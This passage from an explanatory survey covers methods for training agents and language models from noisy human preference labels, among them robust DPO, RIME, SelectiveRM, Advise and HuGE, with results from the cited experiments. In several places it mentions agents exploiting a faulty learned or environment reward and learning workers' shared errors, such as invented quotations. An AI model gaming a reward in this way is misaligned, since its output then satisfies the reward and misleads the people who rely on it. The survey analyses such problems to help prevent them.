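Underestimating the error rate leaves the scores partly shrunken, which is still better than no correction. Overestimating it can be much worse. With m = 74% and an assumed error rate of 30%, the formula gives a preference of 110%. No finite gap between the two scores can produce that, so training pushes them apart for as long as it runs.

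The room for error shrinks as flips become more common. Suppose the true preference is 90%. If the real flip rate is 20%, designers can assume any rate up to 26% without this runaway effect. If the real rate is 40%, the limit is 42%.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate, ε, by cross-validation, trying several values and testing each on comparisons held back from training. Hidden test questions that use very easy pairs give a more direct estimate, because mistakes on them are mostly slips. If workers miss 40 of 200 such questions, the flip rate is probably between 15% and 26%. Because overestimating it is dangerous, designers should choose a value towards the lower end.

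Even with the correct ε, a model that memorises its training labels can still learn the wrong ones. The corrected loss on a single label has no minimum, because the subtracted term grows without limit as the chosen answer's score lead increases. Flipped and correct labels offset each other only if the model has to give similar answers similar scores. A model that can fit each pair separately can keep lowering its loss by widening the chosen answer's lead in every pair, including those with flipped labels.

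Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on film reviews. They trained GPT-2 models to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone, and used a program that rates sentiment to supply the true labels. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, then reversed 40% of the labels at random. Training on the clean labels gave an average reward of 0.99 by either route in the table.

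| Training on the flipped labels | No correction | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing helped with a separate reward model but made DPO slightly worse. The corrected loss did best in both cases, but the conditions suited it perfectly because labels were flipped at random, with the same probability for every pair.

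Robust DPO's advantage was smaller on HH-RLHF, where people chose between answers. With ε set to 0.1, it improved Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for label smoothing.

### Dropping and reversing suspect labels

Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Partway through training, a wrong label is therefore likely to be one to which the model gives a low probability. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, use this to sort the labels for robot tasks while the agent is still learning. At each update, the program checks the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice:

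- If the probability is above a moving cut-off, the program keeps the label.
- If it is below 1 in 1,000, the program reverses the label.
- If it is in between, the program leaves the label out of that update.

The cut-off depends on how well the model fits the trusted labels. Suppose it gives each of them at least a 90.5% chance. If it predicts other clips equally well, it gives a flipped label at most 9.5%, so the program could drop every label below that. But the agent keeps producing new behaviour, and the model may be badly wrong about clips unlike any it has seen. RIME therefore lowers the cut-off when losses vary widely, especially early in training. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off starts at about 2% and later rises to about 6%.

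A reward model with random scores would choose labels badly at the start, so RIME first trains it to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The agent uses this bonus to explore before any comparisons arrive.

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME mostly with simulated workers. The table shows results at a 30% flip rate, measured by total reward for the two walking tasks and success rate for the two robot-arm tasks. All the other methods build on PEBBLE.

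| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping up to 30% of labels, highest loss first | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing barely helped. Dropping the labels with the highest loss came close to RIME on two tasks, but the researchers had set the cutoff to match the real flip rate, which designers would not normally know. RIME used the same settings at every flip rate.

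Each part of RIME contributed to its success rate in Button Press, which fell from 80% to 65% without the early training of the reward model, to 51% without reversals and to 35% when the program didn't drop suspect labels. RIME also did better with more labels, scoring 493 in Walker with 500 comparisons and 741 with 1,000.

RIME also beat PEBBLE when the simulated worker made no mistakes, by 959 to 877 in Walker and by 56% to 37% in Hammer, though the Hammer results varied widely between runs. So some of RIME's advantage comes from something other than handling wrong labels, possibly better early training.

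### Peer selection, weights and mixing

A model that chooses its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. If it wrongly favours one kind of clip, correct labels against that clip disagree with its predictions, so the program drops them and the mistake is never corrected. *TREND* (2025) tries to break this loop by training three reward models at once, each of which selects the comparisons with the smallest loss for another to learn from. If one model has memorised a wrong label, that label may still have a high loss under the others. Designers can also add recordings of expert behaviour as evidence independent of the comparisons. Without such recordings, all three models learn from the same workers, so all three will learn a mistake that most workers share.

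Giving suspect answers less weight is less drastic than dropping them. Hosseini and colleagues describe reliability-aware preference learning, which estimates how reliable each judgement is and uses the estimate as a weight when training a language model's reward model. RGPO also uses weights, but calculates them from several workers' answers to the same question.

Suppose that 60 reliable judgements favour the better answer 80% of the time and 40 unreliable ones favour it 40% of the time. With equal weights, the better answer gets 64% of the votes. Giving the unreliable judgements a quarter of the weight raises that to 74%, and dropping them raises it to 80%. If the reliability estimates are wrong, however, reducing the weight of judgements loses less good evidence than dropping them.

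MCP, short for "mixing corrupted preferences", generates extra training examples from the recorded comparisons to reduce the effect of wrong labels, without trying to identify them. In machine learning, mixing usually means averaging two examples and their labels in the same proportions, so a wrong label is diluted by another that is probably right.

Neither MCP nor RIME uses worker identifiers. For both methods, in the simulated Sweep-Into task that Hosseini and colleagues used, having one worker in four answer at random was therefore equivalent to flipping 12.5% of the labels, and having one in four reverse every answer was equivalent to flipping 25%. MCP learned the task with 12.5% of labels flipped, though less well than RIME, but made almost no progress with 25% flipped.

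### Optimal transport and the flagged labels in HH-RLHF

The methods above judge each label against the model's prediction for the same item. SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, also considers labels on similar items. It uses *optimal transport*, a mathematical technique for finding the cheapest way to match one set of points to another. Here one set contains the answers with their recorded labels and the other contains the same answers with the model's predicted labels. The cost of a match is

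distance in meaning + loss between the recorded and predicted labels.

A full match must include every label, even the wrong ones. SelectiveRM matches only a chosen share of the labels and leaves out those with the highest matching penalty. Suppose five nearly identical answers are labeled safe, safe, safe, safe and unsafe, and the model gives each an 80% chance of being safe. The penalty is about 0.22 for matching a "safe" label and 1.61 for the "unsafe" one. If SelectiveRM has to keep 80% of the labels, it leaves out the "unsafe" one.

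Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets after flipping 20% of the training labels. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM cut the mean squared error by 24% on HelpSteer, 11% on UltraFeedback and 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF. It beat the best of 15 alternatives by only 1% to 8%. Most of the benefit came from leaving labels out, and a version that ignored distance in meaning did almost as well.

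The program also needs an estimate of how many labels to leave out, which Pan and colleagues get from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions. This is the automated check, mentioned earlier, that flagged 38.97% of HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600 samples). The researchers describe these samples only as potentially noisy, and there are two good reasons not to treat the figure as an error rate.

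The first is that SelectiveRM labels each answer separately, for example as good or bad, instead of comparing two answers, so the flagged samples are probably single answers. If a worker correctly picks the less bad of two poor answers, that answer gets the label "good", and a tool that examines it alone may flag it although the worker made no mistake. The flagged shares fit this explanation. They are highest in HH-RLHF and SHP, which both record comparisons, whereas Cleanlab flagged only 1% to 6% of the three datasets that rate answers individually.

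The second reason is that if 39% of labels were flipped at random, even a perfect reward model could match no more than 61% of them. In the jailbreak experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, an ordinary reward model matched workers' helpfulness choices in HH-RLHF 68% of the time. Systematic errors could still be common, because a reward model can learn to predict them.

### When an unexpected answer is right

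A label that the model gives a low probability may be wrong, but it may also come from a careful worker who noticed what others missed, a person with unusual tastes, or a comparison unlike the rest of the data. Methods that look for suspect labels assume that such a label is probably wrong. The invented figures below show how much this assumption can matter. In them, the program flags labels that the model gives a low probability, and the model has learned most workers' habits.

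| Kind of comparison | Labels | Wrong labels | Flagged labels | Flagged labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 40 | 44 | 36 |
| One answer contains a subtle error that most workers miss | 100 | 70 | 24 | 0 |
| A matter of taste, with a 20% minority | 100 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 84 | 36 |

On ordinary comparisons, the method finds 36 of the 40 wrong labels, but fewer than half of all the flagged labels are wrong. On the subtle errors, it flags 24 of the 30 workers who were right and none of the 70 who were wrong. Dropping those 24 labels reduces the share of correct labels from 30% to 8%. Reversing them instead leaves 94 of the 100 labels wrong.

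SelectiveRM's reliance on similar answers can make this worse. Two chatbot answers that differ only in a date are nearly identical in meaning, but one may be true and the other false. A worker who checks the date gives them different labels, and the program may discard the more careful label because it contradicts the labels on similar answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as correct labels do.

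A rule that keeps only the smallest losses drops many close pairs, whether or not their labels are right. If the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the rater chooses, compared with 0.05 for a correct label that the model predicts with 95% confidence. RIME's cut-off would keep the close pairs, which are hard to judge but contain evidence about fine differences. In the crowd experiment by Metcalf and colleagues, training on the pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on random pairs in two of three tasks.

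Designers can check whether flagged labels are mistakes by asking specialists to judge, say, 100 flagged and 100 unflagged comparisons. The specialists need enough time and evidence, and they shouldn't see the original labels. If they disagree with 80 of the flagged labels and 10 of the others, dropping the flagged ones is probably worthwhile. If they disagree with 40 of the flagged labels and 35 of the others, the flags mostly identify something other than mistakes. This check works only for comparisons that have a right answer.

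### Flips that depend on the item

Random flips are equally likely on every comparison. In an *item-dependent* model, the flip rate is a function ε(x) of the comparison x, so it can be higher for long answers, technical subjects or blurred clips. The proof behind the corrected loss still works for each comparison separately, provided designers know ε(x) and it isn't one half.

Using the average rate instead can make the reward model exaggerate differences that workers see easily and understate those they struggle to see. Suppose that half the pairs have a flip rate of 5% and the other half 35%, and that the true preference is always 90%. If designers correct every pair for the average rate of 20%, the pairs with few flips have a fitted preference of 110%, so their leads grow without limit. The pairs with many flips have a fitted preference of 70%, which gives a lead of 0.85 instead of 2.2.

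Correcting for the average flip rate makes the labels slightly worse on pairs where most workers are wrong. In the earlier example of invented quotations, the overall flip rate was 3%, but the honest answer got only 41% of the votes on the affected pairs. Correcting for the 3% rate lowers that share to 40%.

Designers also cannot estimate ε(x) from single labels without further assumptions. A recorded preference of 62% could come from a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 35%, or from a true preference of 62% with no flips. Collecting more labels would make the 62% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between the two explanations. Pan and colleagues note that methods for estimating flip rates often depend on such assumptions and can be fragile with data as complex as text.

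Most of the experiments don't test label flips whose likelihood depends on the item. Chowdhury and colleagues reversed film-review labels at random. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the item, but the flip rates they report depend only on whether the original label was positive or negative.

The evidence for RIME is somewhat broader, because Cheng and colleagues also tested it with the short-sighted simulated worker from *B-Pref*, whose mistakes depend on what happens at the end of each clip. In Walker, RIME earned 952 to PEBBLE's 763, a larger lead than with a perfect worker. In Quadruped, it earned 688 to PEBBLE's 623, about the same lead as with a perfect worker, so its method for finding errors may have contributed little there.

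In a test of RIME with real people, five students who knew nothing about robotics judged 100 pairs of clips of the one-legged Hopper. They were told only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their choices contradicted a reward function that experts had written for the task. RIME still produced an agent that did several backflips in a row, and it clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

If those contradictions had been random, the 100 answers would have carried about as much information as four error-free labels. That seems far too few to teach a backflip, so many of the contradictions were probably not random. They may have occurred on pairs that were nearly equal, or the students may have valued something that the written reward missed. One small group doing one task is too little evidence to tell which. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated workers whose mistakes more closely resemble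 those of real people.

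## Using workers' answers to steer the agent instead of scoring it

RIME and the other corrections still produce a reward learned from people's answers, and the agent maximises that reward along with any errors left in it. Some methods instead use the answers only to influence what the agent tries, and define success separately, such as by a game's score or arrival at a chosen place. A wrong answer can then slow the agent down or send it the wrong way, but it doesn't create a faulty reward for the agent to exploit.

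The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) sorts methods by the stage of learning that the advice affects. *Reward shaping* adds people's feedback to the reward, which the agent still maximises. *Value shaping* changes the agent's estimates of future reward, *policy shaping* changes the probabilities of its actions, and *decision biasing* affects only its current action.

### Advise turns answers into odds

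Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, designed Advise, which learns from "right" and "wrong" labels on single actions, for agents that already receive a reward from their environment. For each action in each state, the program keeps a net count Δ, the number of "right" answers minus the number of "wrong" ones. It assumes that each answer is correct with probability C, the trainer's *consistency*, and that each state has one best action. Going by the feedback alone, the probability that an action is the best one is proportional to

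(C / (1 − C))^Δ.

Suppose the agent can go left or right, and "left" has a net count of +2. If C is 0.8, the odds that left is best are 4² to 1, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. If C is 0.55, the same count gives a probability of only 0.60.

The agent also uses the rewards it has received to estimate the probability that each action is the best one. Its learning algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each action, draws from those ranges many times, and counts how often each action comes out highest. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from the feedback, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

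| Agent's own probability that left is best | After +2 at C = 0.55 | After +2 at C = 0.8 | After +6 at C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 94% | 99.98% |
| 30% | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 14% | 98% |

Two mistaken answers can mislead an agent with little evidence, but they have much less effect on one with good evidence against going left. Six mistaken answers outweigh even that evidence. If trainers are 80% accurate and make independent errors, six in a row would approve a wrong action only about once in 16,000 times, but a shared error can easily produce the same result. After six such approvals, the agent will rarely try the better action, so it gets little new evidence that the trainers were wrong.

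*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) removes this risk by reducing the weight of the advice to zero before training ends. The agent then converges to the best policy for the environment's reward, however bad the advice was, but good advice also loses its influence.

### Advise compared with reward shaping

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4 × 4 grid without hitting a car or falling into water. A simulated trainer supplied the answers. For comparison, the researchers also tried reward shaping, which added a bonus or penalty to the game's reward for each answer.

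The table shows the gain in total reward over 300 games, relative to an agent without feedback and as a fraction of the maximum possible. (The paper's own table swaps the settings of two cases, so the rows below follow its text.)

| Simulated trainer | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every action, always right | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
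| Judges 10% of actions, always right | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Judges half of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Judges every action, right 55% of the time | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The last row, where answers were barely better than guesses, is the most relevant to crowd feedback. With those answers, an agent using Advise did about as well as one with no feedback, while reward shaping made the Pac-Man agent much worse. Turning answers directly into rewards could also trap the agent in endless loops, so the researchers had to keep the bonus very small in Frogger.

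The comparison favours Advise, because it was given the trainer's true consistency (C) while reward shaping kept settings chosen for a perfect trainer. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have helped reward shaping, but argue that those settings depend on the size of the game as well as the trainer, whereas C depends only on the trainer. On a larger Frogger grid with 33,360 states, Advise still helped with its settings unchanged, while reward shaping had almost no effect.

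Advise tolerates some error in C. When trainers were right 80% of the time, setting C to 55% removed nearly all the benefit. Setting it to 100% made the agent learn faster in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare.

### Volunteers who beat the simulated trainer

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) repeated the Pac-Man experiment with 26 volunteers from their campus. The volunteers watched recorded games and pressed one key for a good action and another for a bad one. The researchers then trained agents on each volunteer's answers separately, with C set to 0.7.

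| Source of feedback | Average score, board 2 | Average score, board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |

These are averages over 1,000 games of learning, so they measure how quickly the agents learned. Every agent eventually learned to win. The volunteers did better than the simulated trainer because the simulation was limited to one winning strategy and marked moves from others as wrong. As with the Enduro contractors, answers that contradicted the label assumed to be correct were sometimes more useful than the label.

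Volunteers gave no answer about 30% of the time, and treating silence as approval improved learning. This may be because people stay silent when they are satisfied, or because the recorded games contained mostly sensible moves. Agents did better when the researchers marked every recorded move as good than when they marked every move as bad, which supports the second explanation. Telling volunteers that Pac-Man would treat silence as approval made their feedback less useful, lowering the average score from 447 to 371.

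Cederborg and colleagues also point out that the formula gives too much weight to repeated answers from one person, because someone who misjudges a move once may misjudge it again.

### Several trainers with unknown consistency

Advise requires a value for C in advance and uses only one trainer. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) removes both limits. Its method multiplies all the trainers' probabilities together and estimates each trainer's C while the agent learns.

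Their estimate uses expectation-maximisation, like the Dawid–Skene method, but it also draws on the agent's own experience. If P is the current probability that an action is best, the new estimate of C for that action is

C = [P × (number of "right" answers) + (1 − P) × (number of "wrong" answers)] / (total answers).

Suppose there are two actions, the agent's experience gives one a 90% chance of being best, and a trainer has called that action right three times and wrong once. Starting from C = 0.5, the first estimate is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1) / 4 = 0.70. When the program recalculates P with this C, P rises from 90% to 98%, and the next estimate of C is 0.74. The program averages the estimates over the states the agent visits, so a trainer's record in familiar situations determines how much their answers count in unfamiliar ones.

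The environment's reward also helps prevent the agent from learning exactly the wrong behaviour, because an agent that loses every game by following its trainers has evidence that their feedback is reversed. This evidence takes time to arrive. As long as the agent's own experience gives each of two actions a 50% chance, the estimate of C stays at 0.5 and the feedback has no effect.

Yamagata and colleagues simulated eight trainers with consistencies (C) between 0.2 and 0.9, each of whom judged about a fifth of the actions in Pac-Man. The estimates of C approached the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or with C fixed at 0.8 for everyone. In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. When C was wrongly fixed at 0.8, feedback from the less accurate trainers seriously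 harmed the agent's learning.

### Asking only about uncertain actions

The methods described earlier aim to choose the worker whose answer will be most informative. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) instead choose the most informative actions to ask about. After each episode, the program calculates the probability that each action the agent took was the best available, then asks the trainers about the most uncertain ones.

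Ordinary entropy would call a probability of 50% the most uncertain. But with four actions to choose from, an agent that knows nothing gives each one 25%. The program therefore rescales p to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/(N − 1)),

where N is the number of actions, and calculates the entropy of p′. With four actions, p = 25% becomes p′ = 50% and has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, while p = 50% becomes p′ = 75% and has 0.81 bits.

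Erskine and colleagues tried this on three kinds of grid game and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chooses insulin doses. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a grid without falling into holes, on four maps that range from open to a maze. The grid games used four simulated trainers, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the diabetes task added a fifth with a consistency of 0.7.

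| Task | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 547 | 632 | 661 |
| Taxi | 201 | 209 | 210 |
| Frozen Lake, open map | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, maze | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Blood glucose in range, child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Blood glucose in range, adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
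| Blood glucose in range, adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

The figures for the games summarise the whole learning curve, so a higher number means faster learning. The figures for blood glucose show the share of time in the healthy range during training.

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback. Selecting uncertain actions for feedback made almost no difference in Taxi or on the easy Frozen Lake map, but it raised the maze score by 38%. Erskine and colleagues suggest that selection matters most when success depends on passing through a few narrow points. Where many routes work, the agent can be uncertain between two equally good actions, and feedback on them helps little.

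The diabetes result is the most striking, but it covers one simulated patient per age group, with five training runs each. The trainers' answers came from an existing insulin controller with errors added, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn quickly from a faulty copy of a working controller, not that a crowd could manage insulin.

The program also began by assuming that every trainer was right about 90% of the time, and gave that assumption as much weight as 100 answers. Even if it could tell which later answers were correct, it would need 200 answers from the trainer with a consistency of 0.3 before it stopped treating that trainer's approval as evidence for an action. In tests on Pac-Man, a known consistency worked better than an estimated one, so measuring each trainer's consistency with a few hidden test questions might be a cheaper solution.

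All of these versions of Advise count answers separately for each state, which is impossible when the states are camera images that never repeat exactly. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replace the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is right. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### HuGE: comparisons that choose where to explore

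Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE, needs no reward formula from the environment. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, designed it for tasks in which a robot has to reach a particular state, such as a kitchen with certain doors open. It runs two kinds of learning side by side:

1. A worker sees two states that the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. A network called the *goal selector* learns an estimated distance d to the goal from these answers, using the Bradley–Terry model.
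2. The program picks a state that the robot has already reached, with probability proportional to e^(−αd), where α sets how strongly the estimates count. The robot goes back to that state and tries random actions from there.
3. The policy learns from what happened. If a series of actions ended with the microwave open, the program stores it as a correct example of how to open the microwave, whatever the robot was trying to do. This is called *hindsight relabelling*.

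Workers' answers affect only the first two steps. If wrong answers send the robot to a dead end, it still learns an accurate but useless route there.

The random choice in the second step limits the damage further. If two states have estimated distances of 1 and 3 and α is 1, the program picks the nearer one 88% of the time. If workers' mistakes swap the two distances, it still picks the state that is really nearer 12% of the time. Torne and colleagues say that bad feedback therefore only slows the search, but the delay can be very long. If workers share an error that makes the right state seem 10 units further away than a wrong one, the program picks the wrong one about 22,000 times as often as the right one.

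### What HuGE was tested on

Torne and colleagues first compared HuGE with the 2017 method of learning a reward from comparisons and maximising it, using a simulated worker on six simulated tasks. They also ran the PPO algorithm on the formula the simulated worker used to choose its answers. The table shows the average final distance from the goal, so lower is better. The units differ between tasks.

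| Task | HuGE | Reward learned from comparisons | The worker's own formula as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four connected rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.5 | 12.8 |

HuGE clearly beat the learned reward, but not because of wrong answers, since PPO also failed at stacking and building in the last column, which involves no workers. The formulas were crude, and HuGE probably did better because it explores from promising states and learns from every attempt. The learned reward did much worse than the formula behind it only in the rooms and the maze.

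In a separate test, Torne and colleagues added random errors to the simulated worker's distances in the four rooms. HuGE took longer as the errors grew but still reached the goal. With large errors, the goal selector favoured three places, only one of which was the goal, and the robot learned to reach all three. Torne and colleagues argue that an agent maximising the same scores would have settled in the wrong place. Because the errors were random, the test gives little evidence about mistakes that most workers share.

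The crowd experiment used the simulated kitchen. The team recruited 109 unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, all acquaintances of their collaborators, and suggested that each answer 30 comparisons, which took about two minutes. Their 2,678 answers produced better results than the simulated worker's answers, and better results than 1,670 answers from four people. However, the crowd gave 60% more answers than the four people, so the benefit may not come from having more people. Acquaintances who volunteer two minutes also have less reason to click at random than workers paid per item.

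HuGE then trained a real robot arm to move socks, using about 130 comparisons, and to draw the letter U, using 150. Sock training took 20 or 30 hours (the paper gives both figures) and drawing took six. Training for each task started from five human demonstrations. According to the paper's appendix, one person supplied all the answers for each task, although MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* credits the 109 volunteers. The robot results therefore show that the method works with very little feedback, but they don't test it with feedback from a crowd.

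Someone also had to put the socks or the drawing board back after each attempt, or build a device to do it. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) extends HuGE so that the robot alternates between reaching the goal and returning to the start. The robot may not be able to get from its current position to a state it reached earlier, so the program considers only states the robot has often reached from similar positions. This version uses comparisons from paid Mechanical Turk workers.

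### The price of a separate standard

Advise needs a reward from the environment, but most projects collect human feedback because they have no such reward. The Pac-Man agents would have learned to win without any trainers, but more slowly. The agent can also still exploit a faulty environment reward, just as it can exploit a faulty reward model.

HuGE needs a goal that designers can show as a state, so it doesn't suit tasks in which how the agent acts matters more than the result. Cederborg and colleagues give the example of dancing, where the dancer may finish in the same place whether or not the steps were right. The crowd-trained robot that ran when it should have walked is a similar case, because it would pass through the same places either way.

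Showing the goal as a picture can also bring back errors of perception. The real robot's states were 64 × 64 pixel images. At that size, an image of the gripper placed in front of the object, as in the earlier trick, might match a picture of a real grasp, and the policy would learn the trick as a correct way to reach the goal.

### Tasks that only people can judge

Open-ended writing has no environment reward and no goal state. If designers applied Advise to a language model anyway, the agent's own policy would simply be the original model, and the probability of each text would be proportional to

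original probability × (C / (1 − C))^Δ.

This is the earlier formula for training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, with net votes in place of the reward. If most workers like an invented quotation, each of their votes makes it more likely, and no independent evidence counteracts them.

Hindsight relabelling carries over only to properties a program can check. A model that tries to write a 14-line poem and produces 12 lines has still written a correct example of a 12-line poem, and can learn from it. No program can reliably check whether the poem is moving, and if workers judge this instead, their answers become the training labels again.

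Software can partly check the results of some writing tasks, for example by running tests on a computer program or a proof checker on a formal proof. Workers could then mark which of several unfinished attempts looks most promising, and a wrong mark would waste computing time but wouldn't make a false proof count as true. A weak check gives less protection, as with the programs that passed two simple tests but failed the full set.

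For essays or advice, designers could still have one group of people find promising drafts and another judge them. A large crowd could pick 10 of 100 drafts, and specialists with more time could judge those 10. Only the specialists' choices would train the reward model. A careless vote from the crowd might then eliminate a good draft, but it would not directly reward a bad one.

Workers' shared errors could still affect which drafts the specialists see. If the crowd prefers long drafts, all 10 will be long, and the specialists will never see a short one. Picking half of the drafts at random would help, for the same reason that HuGE sometimes explores from states that look unpromising. None of these studies tried such a scheme on writing, and any mistakes the specialists share would still become part of the reward.
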